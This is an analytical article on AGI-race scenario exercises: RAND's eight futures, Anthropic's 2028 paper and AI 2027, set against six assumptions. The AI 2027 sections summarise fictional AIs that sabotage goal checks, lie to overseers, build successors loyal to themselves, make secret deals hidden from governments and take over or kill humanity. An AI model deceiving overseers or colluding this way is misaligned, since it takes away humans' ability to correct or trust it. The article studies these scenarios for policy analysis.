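# Scenario exercises in which one country reaches AGI first and uses its lead to dictate foreign policy

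## What these exercises are and what they assume

In a country-first AGI scenario, one state, nearly always the United States or China, builds artificial general intelligence before its rival, stays ahead, and dictates terms to everyone else. In most versions this happens within a few years. Think tanks, AI researchers and some governments explore these scenarios through written narratives, tabletop exercises or mathematical models. AI theorists were the first to study the subject, and mainstream security scholars now do too. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), for which it and RAND, an American policy research organisation, commissioned papers from specialists in AI, international relations and national security.

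Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, uses the term for AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A country could meet the second definition well before the first, so it matters which one a writer uses. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people in every field.

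A short timeline is the assumption that AGI will arrive within a few years of the time of writing. A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of its rival's, usually measured in months. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes up often in this literature because governments can stop chips at a border more easily than they can stop ideas.

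### Forecasts, scenarios, tabletop exercises and models

A written scenario describes one possible future in enough detail that readers can see how each step leads to the next. A forecast, by contrast, attaches a probability or a date to an event and can be checked later. The future in a scenario need not be the most likely one. Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose high-impact futures over probable ones, tested them in 26 interviews, and warn that their scenarios are "not meant to be predictions". A good scenario can show what would have to be true for an outcome to happen, but not how likely that outcome is. Vivid detail can mislead readers about the likelihood, since every added event is one more thing that has to happen.

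In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers facing an invented crisis while a facilitator runs the session. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND series in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads the players through an emergency that is also a sign of a larger AI transformation. In the exercises reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day session in 2025 for CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Organisers learn what people in such posts notice, argue about and recommend under pressure, but not whether the crisis will occur. The way an American plays a Chinese leader is also weak evidence about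 Chinese leaders.

A formal model is the most abstract of these tools. The modeller writes down each country's options and how much it values each outcome (its payoffs), then derives what a country pursuing those payoffs would do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the AGI race this way, then adds shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, to see whether cooperation becomes worthwhile. Because the modeller chooses the payoffs, a flawless derivation can still fail to describe what real countries would do.

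Except for the forecasts, all of this work explores what would follow if AGI arrived in a particular way. CNAS stipulates that AGI is imminent or already exists, and RAND does something similar. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd accept AGI as a technically credible possibility because planning on the opposite assumption would leave the United States without ideas if AGI arrived. That is a sound reason to prepare for AGI, but it doesn't support any particular arrival date.

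### From a philosopher's definition to national strategy

The mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design better machines, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how an intelligence explosion would affect competition between rival AI projects. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as a superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for the leading project to achieve "complete world domination".

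Bostrom used an example to show how a modest lead could grow into such an advantage. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month head start would reach superintelligence at month twelve, three months before its rival reached the self-improvement point. If the same progress took decades, he thought, several projects would probably advance at a similar pace and none would get far ahead.

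World domination is a very high standard, and readers disagreed early on about whether anything in history had met it. In the online book discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945 as an example. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

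For some years American politicians and executives talked about an AI race with China without making clear whether they meant domination or ordinary economic rivalry. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, dates the end of this ambiguity to 2024. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the United States had to get it first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission then recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

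Mateusz treats all these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term, which seems hasty. The United States has had military superiority over most countries for decades without dominating them in anything like Bostrom's sense. The strategists of 2024 also changed the winner from a project, which for Bostrom could be a company, a state programme or the AI itself, to a country. They therefore assumed that a government would direct whatever its companies built.

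By 2025, papers on strategy had taken up the idea, and it had critics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology as a component of national power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) examines the case for racing, which it calls "decisive military advantage", and concludes that the race is self-defeating. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that the first developer will overpower everyone else the dominance doctrine. It contrasts this with an extinction doctrine, in which people lose control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance between states.

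### The six assumptions

Pavel and colleagues drew on a RAND planning method for their AGI scenarios. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed the method with the US Army and described it in *Assumption-Based Planning*. They believed that in very uncertain times, a plan built for one most-likely future can go badly wrong. The planner first lists the assumptions a plan depends on and keeps those whose failure would force a significant change to it, then identifies which of these could plausibly fail within the planning period. For each vulnerable assumption, the planner names signposts (events that show it weakening), shaping actions (steps to influence whether it holds) and hedging actions (preparations in case it fails).

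Dewar's later book of the same title includes a case close to this report's subject. In 1987, analysts noticed that a proposed military doctrine depended on the United States keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was implicit, though it was reasonable and proved correct. Once the analysts pointed it out, the planners changed the doctrine to address how much depended on that lead.

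The scenario in which one country gets AGI first and dictates terms can be broken down in the same way into six assumptions, all of which must hold: AGI arrives early, one country clearly wins the race, its lead lasts, it can turn that lead into power, other countries comply, and its government controls the AI.

The assumption that AGI arrives early matters because the writers reason from today's companies, chip supplies and alliances. Mateusz points out that the longer AGI takes, the greater the chance that accidents and unknowns will decide who gets it. The assumption fails if progress plateaus, or if developers turn to narrower tools because they find them more profitable. Forecasts vary widely. Amadori and colleagues found dates as early as 2026 to 2029 among believers in the dominance doctrine, while AI researchers in a survey cited by Pavel and colleagues gave even odds of machines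 automating all human tasks by 2047.

The exercises also assume a clear winner, a country that reaches AGI distinctly first and knows that it has, because a government unsure whether it has won is in a poor position to issue demands. This assumption would fail if two countries reached AGI within weeks of each other, or if nobody could tell when the threshold had been crossed. Mitre and Predd call the threshold "potentially unknowable", and CNAS warns that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. Because there are several definitions of AGI, Washington and Beijing could each believe that they were ahead, or each fear that they were behind.

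A lasting lead is one that holds or widens for long enough to use. The argument for it is Good's: if AI does the research, whoever has the better AI improves faster. Amadori and colleagues describe this feedback as the reason believers think even a small early gap could become insurmountable, and RAND economists have a related concept, decisive economic advantage. The most direct way for the assumption of a lasting lead to fail is theft. Aschenbrenner, who strongly favors an American lead, wrote in 2024 that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. The follower could also catch up through imitation, or because of diminishing returns at the frontier.

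The exercises assume that the leading country can convert its AGI lead into power. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological edge of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar gap. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after that defeat, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Mateusz adds that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require undermining a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation, and they doubt that a leader would gain such an advantage if AI spread gradually through economies as industrial technology did. CNAS argues that AGI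 adds to a country's power only if it does specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. The assumption fails if the leader has brilliant models but its factories, armed forces and ministries are slow to use them.

The assumption of compliance by others is that rivals and allies will give way when they see the lead, but they might not. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander compares the rival's position to that of a country that learns its enemy will have the nuclear bomb next year, and can either surrender or gamble on destroying the programme. Mateusz lists responses ranging from hindering the leader's project or starting a matching one to a pre-emptive strike. Allies could also build their own systems or decline to join in the pressure. Any of this resistance would break the assumption, and some of it could come before the leader's project is finished.

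Government control of the AI requires that the system do what its operators intend and that the operators answer to the state. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance and extinction doctrines diverge on whether the first condition will hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, in which case using it to dominate other countries may be a fundamentally flawed strategy. A company that refused an order or sold the same model to everyone would leave its government with much less to bargain with.

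### What happens when all six must hold

A scenario can be implausible even when each of its six assumptions looks plausible. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each assumption independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold would be about 26% (0.8⁶). At 90% each, it would be 53%, and at 60% each, under 5%.

The weak point of that calculation is that it treats the six assumptions as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI improves itself explosively. If it does, each assumption has a 95% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, 65%. Each assumption still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all six hold rises to about 41%, because one underlying fact makes them tend to hold or fail together. Early arrival, a clear winner and a lasting lead are plausibly correlated in this way.

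Compliance may move in the opposite direction, because the more decisive a lead looks, the more reason a rival has to act before it is complete. If the chance of compliance were only 50% in the cases where the other five assumptions held, the joint figure would fall from 26% to about 16%. The estimate for each assumption should therefore be conditional on the earlier ones having come true. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice, and splitting one assumption into three without raising the estimate for each will lower the joint figure for no good reason.

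### Three meanings of dictating foreign policy

How much of the chain a scenario needs depends on what its author means by dictating policy. Authors often switch between meanings, and Aschenbrenner uses three in a single essay.

The mildest is setting the rules for AI. He wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build nuclear weapons. A country with the best models and chips could try this by attaching conditions to their use. It would not need the power to disarm anyone, but a rival with adequate models of its own could ignore the conditions.

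Bargaining from strength goes further, because the leader asks for concessions on other matters and gives the other side something in return. Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposes offering China a deal once an American win is certain, with non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for non-proliferation and safety norms. Amodei's plan to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the democratic coalition is similar. Mateusz distinguishes this privileged bargaining position from a decisive advantage, because a country with only a privileged bargaining position still has to compromise.

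Coercing a rival means making it act against its will by threat or force. Strategists call coercion by threat compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims only to stop another state from acting. Aschenbrenner moves to this third meaning when he writes of eliminating an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it can be used. Coercion of this kind requires all six assumptions to hold in their strongest form. Evidence that a lead of some months would help a country write technical standards or negotiate better trade terms is not evidence that it could make a nuclear power give up its weapons.

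## Written scenarios in which the United States leads

Three scenarios from 2025 and 2026 give the United States the lead, but they differ widely on where the lead comes from, how long it lasts and how Washington uses it to influence other governments. The United States is more than a year ahead in one scenario and up to two years ahead in another. In the third, it is two months ahead and loses that lead before it wins.

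### RAND's "The New '90s"

Pavel and colleagues published their eight AGI scenarios in July 2025 to get American policymakers to consider futures they might otherwise dismiss as strange. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. They preferred high-impact futures to likely ones because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify some preparation.

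The team first reviewed the academic literature, which offered little theory, and then added public statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They discussed an early set of scenarios with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers in the 26 interviews, which lasted about an hour each, and then rewrote the set. The interviewees repeatedly raised the question of how many actors would be able to build AGI, and this centralisation of development became one of the study's two axes. The other axis is the geopolitical outcome, which has four possible values because interviewees generally disliked asking only whether America would win or lose. Together the axes make eight combinations.

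| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| AGI strengthens the United States | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the US and its allies adopt AGI fastest and keep chips from rivals | *The New '90s*: Washington controls the leading AGI |
| AGI strengthens US adversaries | *Cold War 2*: China draws level | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China gains |
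| AGI weakens both | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI spreads to many states, companies and smaller groups | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control |
| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both powers skirt | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears a permanent American lead and turns to force |

In "The New '90s", AI proves much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so it would be dangerous to give everyone access to it. The US government therefore takes direct control of AGI development, in close partnership with the companies building it. Everyone else falls more than a year behind in creating AGI and years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in fields such as materials science and biology, the economy grows very fast, and military power grows with it. By the end, the US government decides who may use the most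 advanced AGI and how to share the benefits.

In this vignette, the United States gets its influence by controlling access to something other states want. This fits the milder meanings of dictating policy, but the vignette includes no conditions for access and no decisions by foreign governments.

Pavel and colleagues are also vague about why the lead lasts. They suggest that export controls might work, that better security might stop theft, or that foreign developers might fail to find a technical route that needs fewer chips, but they don't choose between these explanations. The choice matters because if the lead rests on export controls, the United States still needs its allies. In their coalition scenario, they point out that it can't keep chips from its adversaries without allied help, because it doesn't control the supply chain alone. "The New '90s" assumes an America that relies far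 less on the rest of the world, but self-sufficiency at home wouldn't stop a foreign firm from selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Of the six assumptions, the team states government control most explicitly. They assume that the state directs development and that alignment succeeds, meaning that the AI reliably pursues the goals its operators intend. The scenario has a clear winner by definition. It includes a lasting lead and the conversion of that lead into power but explains little about either, and it gives no date for AGI's arrival. On compliance, the team assumes that adversaries have become too weak to challenge American leadership.

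That last assumption looks less plausible when compared with "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which begins from much the same position. In that scenario, China sees the American lead growing, expects to fall behind permanently, and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. "The New '90s" does not explain why China would hold back while it could still act.

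In an earlier version of the idea, which the team put to interviewees as "The SuperAGIPower", one country predominates, harnesses AGI and "(somehow) self-protects" while others are left out. The "somehow" openly marks a problem that the finished scenario doesn't solve, which is how the country would protect itself. The interview script listed this future among the failures of governance. That is compatible with classifying the finished scenario as one that strengthens the United States, because such an outcome can still be bad for the world.

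The comparison in the title also deserves some caution. Pavel and colleagues liken the outcome to America's position after the Cold War, but admit that their historical analogies are weak here. In 1998, when American dominance was near its peak, India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons despite American opposition.

### Anthropic's scenario one

*2028*, a policy paper that the AI company Anthropic released in May 2026, centres on two short scenarios. They differ mainly in how American policymakers handle China's access to American chips and models. In scenario one they close the loopholes that allow this access, while in scenario two they leave them open and Chinese AI stays close behind. Anthropic presents evidence about the present competition but reports no interviews, exercises or probabilities for either scenario. It says its aim is to illustrate how today's policy choices could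 shape 2028.

This paper uses "transformative AI" as its threshold rather than AGI. Anthropic associates it with a "country of geniuses in a data center" and expects it to have arrived by 2028. It estimates that American models are now at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. In scenario one, that lead grows to 12–24 months by 2028 and is still widening. An American company releases a much better model that year, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

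The lead comes from compute. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and the resulting models help to design their successors. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting banned chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the United States stops all three, the compute gap should lead to a gap in capability. The size of that gap is uncertain, because Anthropic also credits Chinese labs with world-class talent. If talent explains more of their success than Anthropic thinks, closing the loopholes would produce a smaller lead.

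The United States turns its lead into influence through the market. The world economy comes to depend on American AI, and Chinese companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. The lead also makes the United States and its allies more attractive partners. A larger coalition brings a bigger market for American AI and more say over global norms, while talented people keep moving to where the best work is happening. All of this strengthens the lead, and the cycle repeats. Eventually, Washington has "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

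This is bargaining from strength, which raises the question of what China would get in return. The most valuable things the United States could offer are chips and access to its best models, both of which Anthropic wants to withhold. Refusing to sell something gives the seller leverage only if there are terms on which it would sell, and Anthropic names none. It says that a large American lead offers the best prospects for talks with China on AI safety. That may be true, but a Chinese government that expected the restrictions to stay whatever it did would have little reason to make concessions.

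Anthropic dislikes calling the competition a "race" because the word can falsely imply a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It describes a continuing contest over four things: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first, but accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic treats the conversion assumption more carefully than RAND does, and its account makes an American lead look more like a strong market position than a decisive strategic advantage.

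The paper isn't entirely consistent about whether the race has a finish line. Anthropic writes of a "race for compute" and wants to "lock in" the lead while that is possible. If the self-reinforcing cycle worked as described, China would eventually be too far behind to matter, which would be hard to distinguish from a finish line.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in scenario one, since it sells some of the American models that would become the backbone of the world economy. It asks policymakers to tighten chip controls and enforce them better, to act against distillation, including with a law clarifying that distillation attacks are illegal, and to support American AI exports. The first two would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the last would enlarge its market. None of this makes the analysis wrong, but it is a reason to look for costs the scenario leaves out, such as allies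 resenting their dependence on American suppliers or China retaliating.

Anthropic doesn't discuss the government's control of AI in the scenario. A few private companies own the leading models, yet "the United States" gains leverage over Beijing. Washington could use export licences to direct where the companies sell, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the government would do so or what would happen if a company objected. No AI system in the scenario pursues its own goals. Anthropic discusses safety elsewhere in the paper, mostly as an argument for a large lead, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly when rivals are close.

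### AI 2027 and its two endings

In the third scenario, AI systems with their own goals drive the plot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month from mid-2025. The team started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They scrapped the result and began again many times, and ran tabletop exercises along the way. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that people often talked about an AI takeover without working out what it would look like. The team wanted to write something concrete that others could dispute.

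In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and begins to merge its companies' efforts into one national project. In February 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model. The US retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage. By August, OpenBrain's AIs make its research on algorithms 25 times faster than people could manage alone. The speedup is 10 times at DeepCent, which is two months behind.

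OpenBrain's next system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers did not intend, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their attempts to check its goals. Someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then vote on whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that a pause could give China the lead, and the story splits depending on the result.

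In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. China, now three months behind, realises that American AI may soon be able to bring down its government, and offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The President turns them down because America is winning. Both countries then hand their armed forces and economies to AI systems that are secretly misaligned. The systems arrange a sham peace in 2029, and in 2030 a successor they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

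#### How a narrow lead becomes a bargain

In the "slowdown" ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. Its replacement reasons in plain English, which makes plotting hard to hide. The new system is also much less capable, speeding up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December 2027 the United States has lost its lead.

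The United States rebuilds its lead by directing more compute to OpenBrain. The President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five nearest American competitors and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times what DeepCent has. China considers going to war, and diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared research project and an international inspectorate. They reach no agreement, because neither government wants to be seen giving way or trusts the other to keep its word.

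By February 2028, OpenBrain's research runs at 200 times human speed and DeepCent's at 150, while American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%. OpenBrain's AI, which is now aligned, gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until America can crush China, or make a deal. The President decides to race, reasoning that there will still be time for a deal before any war turns nuclear. Both countries start building robot factories and weapons.

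DeepCent-2 is misaligned because DeepCent couldn't stop to fix it without falling further behind. American diplomats warn the Chinese of this in June and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. In July, without its government's knowledge, DeepCent-2 offers a deal to the American system, Safer-4. Safer-4 gets most of the resources of outer space and freedom to act as it likes on Earth, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest of space. For a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government.

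The two systems hide their real bargain behind a public peace treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. To enforce the treaty, they design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to uphold it, and chips that can run only that AI. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace, and cheating becomes more dangerous as the replacement proceeds. A country that cheated when 30% of its chips had been replaced would have to fight that 30% as well as everything its rival has. The same AI and chips secretly enforce the real bargain. Safer-4 reports all of this truthfully to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty.

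China's leaders find out around 2030. Pro-democracy protests break out, the government's own AI sabotages attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other conflicts end in America's favour, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

The United States dictates the outcome, but not in the way the strategists of 2024 had in mind. The Chinese government loses because its AI betrays it, not because it yields to American power, and that requires the American system to be aligned and the Chinese one to be misaligned. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal, Safer-4 would have faced an opponent almost as capable as itself, backed by a nuclear-armed state. The American compute advantage would still have mattered, since the American side's greater strength sets the terms of the secret bargain, but nothing in the story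 suggests that it would have brought down the Chinese government.

#### Who is in charge at the end

"American control" is also a loose description, because Safer-4 answers to the Oversight Committee, made up of five to ten technology executives and a similar number of officials, including the President. The committee allows a fair election in 2028 by giving both parties equal help from the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't think this arrangement could last. They think the committee would eventually have to hand its power to democratic institutions or use the AI to subvert them, and they find both outcomes plausible. The government-control assumption therefore holds only in part, since the AI obeys its operators but the story ends without settling whether they answer to the state.

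The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, doesn't recommend either ending. It describes the slowdown branch as its best guess at how people might muddle through, with a lot of luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles. It expects an international race to superintelligence to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

#### Later revisions to the dates

Lifland told Filan that the year in the title was the median estimate of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when work began in early 2024. By publication, his estimate had moved somewhat later. The rest of the team made only the weaker claim that 2027 was one of the most likely single years.

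Since then the estimates have moved in both directions. The group now tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. In the story, a slightly stronger version of the milestone arrives in March 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The team also conceded that China did not appear to have merged its AI projects in mid-2026,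 although it does so in the story.

If the timeline slipped by about a year, AGI would still arrive early, but different people would make the decisions. If the automated coder arrived in early 2028 and everything else kept the story's pace, the July 2028 bargain would move to about mid-2029, after a new American president had taken office.

### The three scenarios compared

| | Pavel and colleagues, "The New '90s" | Anthropic, scenario one | Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending |
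|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | More than a year in creating AGI, years in using it | 12 to 24 months and growing | Two months, then none, then a small but growing edge |
| Source of the lead | Left open: export controls, security, or rivals' technical failure | Chip controls and limits on distillation | Half the world's AI compute in one project, plus cyberattacks on China |
| Instrument of influence | Control over access to AGI | The world's reliance on American AI, and a coalition that sets norms | A secret bargain between the two countries' AI systems |
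| Fate of China | Too weak to challenge the United States | Behind, with customers in a few autocracies, and under pressure to cooperate | A coup and elections in 2030, then an American-led world government |
| AI misalignment | Assumed away | Absent from the scenario | Decides the outcome: the American AI is aligned and the Chinese AI isn't |

The length of the lead is a poor guide to how much power the United States ends up with. The slowdown ending has the shortest lead and ends with American control of the world, while Anthropic's scenario, which may have the longest, ends with leverage in negotiations. The outcomes differ mostly because of the speed of AI progress, as in Bostrom's example. In *AI 2027*, a few weeks can be worth years of ordinary research.

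None of the three scenarios shows Washington making a demand and the Chinese government knowingly giving in. RAND's vignette has no negotiations, and Anthropic's scenario ends once the leverage exists. In the slowdown ending, the clearest American request is to examine DeepCent-2, which Beijing refuses, and the treaty that China later accepts is a deception. China comes closest to knowingly submitting in the race ending, when it makes an offer that the Americans reject. This is a large omission for scenarios about one country dictating terms to another, and it means this kind of work gives very little support to the assumption that the other country would comply.

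### Coherence and probability

Writing out a full scenario can reveal difficulties that an abstract argument for slowing down would hide. Lifland told Filan that the team spent some time trying to write a better ending, one that would turn out well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They couldn't write one they found realistic, because a longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they didn't believe. Their failure is evidence about what these five writers found credible, and someone who knew more about arms control might succeed.

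Comparing stories that share a starting point also reveals hidden assumptions. "The New '90s" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing" both begin with a growing American lead, so China's reaction must be what makes one peaceful and the other violent. A reader who finds the first scenario convincing can ask what they assumed about that reaction, and why.

Any long story is unlikely to come true in every detail, but a realistic scenario must also include some particular events that its authors consider improbable. Lifland pointed out that a writer can't simply choose the most likely event at each step. If there is a 3% chance of something extraordinary every month, a story written that way would contain no surprises, yet the chance of at least one over three years would be about 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶). Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs develop in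 *AI 2027*, and those goals determine much of what follows.

The number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is, either. *AI 2027* has two endings, but its authors thought the race ending more plausible and wrote the other partly because a single ending might have made them look too certain. The United States comes out stronger in two of RAND's eight futures because the grid has four outcomes and two columns, so each outcome appears twice.

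## Written scenarios in which China leads or draws level

China gains on the United States in two of RAND's eight futures and nearly catches up in the second of Anthropic's scenarios. It does not clearly build AGI first in any of the three. Instead, it does well by putting AI to use faster, selling it more cheaply or matching American models. These scenarios therefore offer little guidance on what Beijing would do if it built AGI first.

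### RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage"

In this vignette, AGI suits authoritarian governments, which can introduce it quickly and contain the disruption it causes. China works it into its economy and society before any other country. Robots run by loyal AI take over low-skilled jobs. Automated surveillance maps who knows whom, so the authorities can influence whole groups and repress individual dissidents with almost perfect accuracy.

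China also offers surveillance systems, infrastructure investment and shared computing power to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States has too many problems at home to respond. Disinformation weakens trust in its institutions, automation causes high unemployment, and unrest grows. Its protectionist policies, meant to avoid dependence on Chinese factories, slow growth and strain relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

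Pavel and colleagues place this scenario among the futures in which one actor leads AGI development, but the only lead they describe is in commercialising AGI and spreading it through society. They don't say who built it first. China gains influence by supplying things other governments want, and, as in "The New '90s", nobody makes a demand that another state has to obey.

The team assumes that AGI would remove weaknesses that have held authoritarian states back. They note that many Western intellectuals and policymakers feared during the Cold War that Soviet central planning would outperform markets, and that events had proved them wrong by 1991. They think AGI might change the result, and cite Chinese experiments with AI in urban planning as an early sign. Those experiments are weak evidence, because software that helps officials run a city doesn't show that a government could plan a whole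 economy.

Autocrats struggle to get honest information because subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues, citing the economist Ronald Wintrobe, call this the "dictator's dilemma". Their boldest suggestion is that AGI could solve it, "being inherently loyal and presumably truthful".

But engineers have to train an AI to be loyal, and in "The AGI Coup", the next scenario in the same study, they fail. The study also notes that human overseers sometimes defer to a flawed automated judgment, especially when a decision is urgent or the judgment is hard to check. A ruler who turned to an AI because he distrusted his ministers would be very vulnerable to this. The Chinese AI researcher Zeng Yi told People's Daily (2026) that today's method of instilling human values, training models on people's feedback, will probably not work on superintelligence.

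Even an obedient AI might not end the dilemma. The engineers who maintained it would have the same reasons as the ministers to keep the ruler happy, and he could order them to retrain it if it gave him bad news. The AI would also depend partly on reports from officials who inflate their figures. It could catch some false figures by checking them against satellite images or electricity use, so AGI might well improve the information an autocrat receives, but that is a much weaker claim than the one in the scenario.

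The premise that China would keep order at home is also open to doubt. In the September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing, warns that AI could turn employment into a privilege and divide society into those who control AI and those it controls. Di expects the great powers that thrive to be those with flexible and resilient institutions. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology who introduces the English translation, writes that China will not escape the disruption.

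In RAND's "The New '90s" scenario, American policymakers and companies find ways to manage the social effects of AGI, while in "Authoritarian Advantage" they don't. Pavel and colleagues suggest that democracies might adopt AGI more slowly because privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation all take time, but those laws exist in both scenarios. Much of the difference between an American and a Chinese success therefore comes from an assumption about American domestic politics, which has little to do with who is ahead in AI.

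### Two versions of parity

RAND's other scenario of Chinese gains, "Cold War 2", ends in a draw. The United States and China each try to keep AGI research and resources from the other, but both build roughly equivalent systems. They compete for influence through investment and partnerships, and each tries to lock other nations into using its AGI. Autonomous ships and aircraft around Taiwan and in the South China Sea raise the risk of an unintended clash. Pavel and colleagues count this scenario as strengthening America's adversaries because they measure each country against its position before AGI. The United States starts ahead, so a draw is a gain for China, though it doesn't let China dictate to the United States.

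Anthropic's scenario two is also about parity. In 2028, Chinese models are "only a few months behind" American ones because Washington has loosened some chip controls and left open the channels it closes in scenario one. China then makes better use of the AI it has. The government pushes companies and ministries to adopt it through "AI+" policies, and the armed forces add it to an already advanced cyber force, which breaks into critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries.

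Anthropic also explains how China could sell computing abroad despite being short of chips. Chinese companies meet demand at home with American chips, which they buy under licence or obtain through those same channels. This frees China's own older chips for export. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and use them to run second-tier models that are cheap and good enough. Beijing gains significant influence over those markets.

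Anthropic's own figures make it doubtful that China could export much computing this way. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Even if Huawei exported everything it made, it would supply a small share of the world's needs. Anthropic claims only a "non-trivial and rapidly growing segment" of the global economy for Chinese systems, which fits those figures better than Chinese dominance would.

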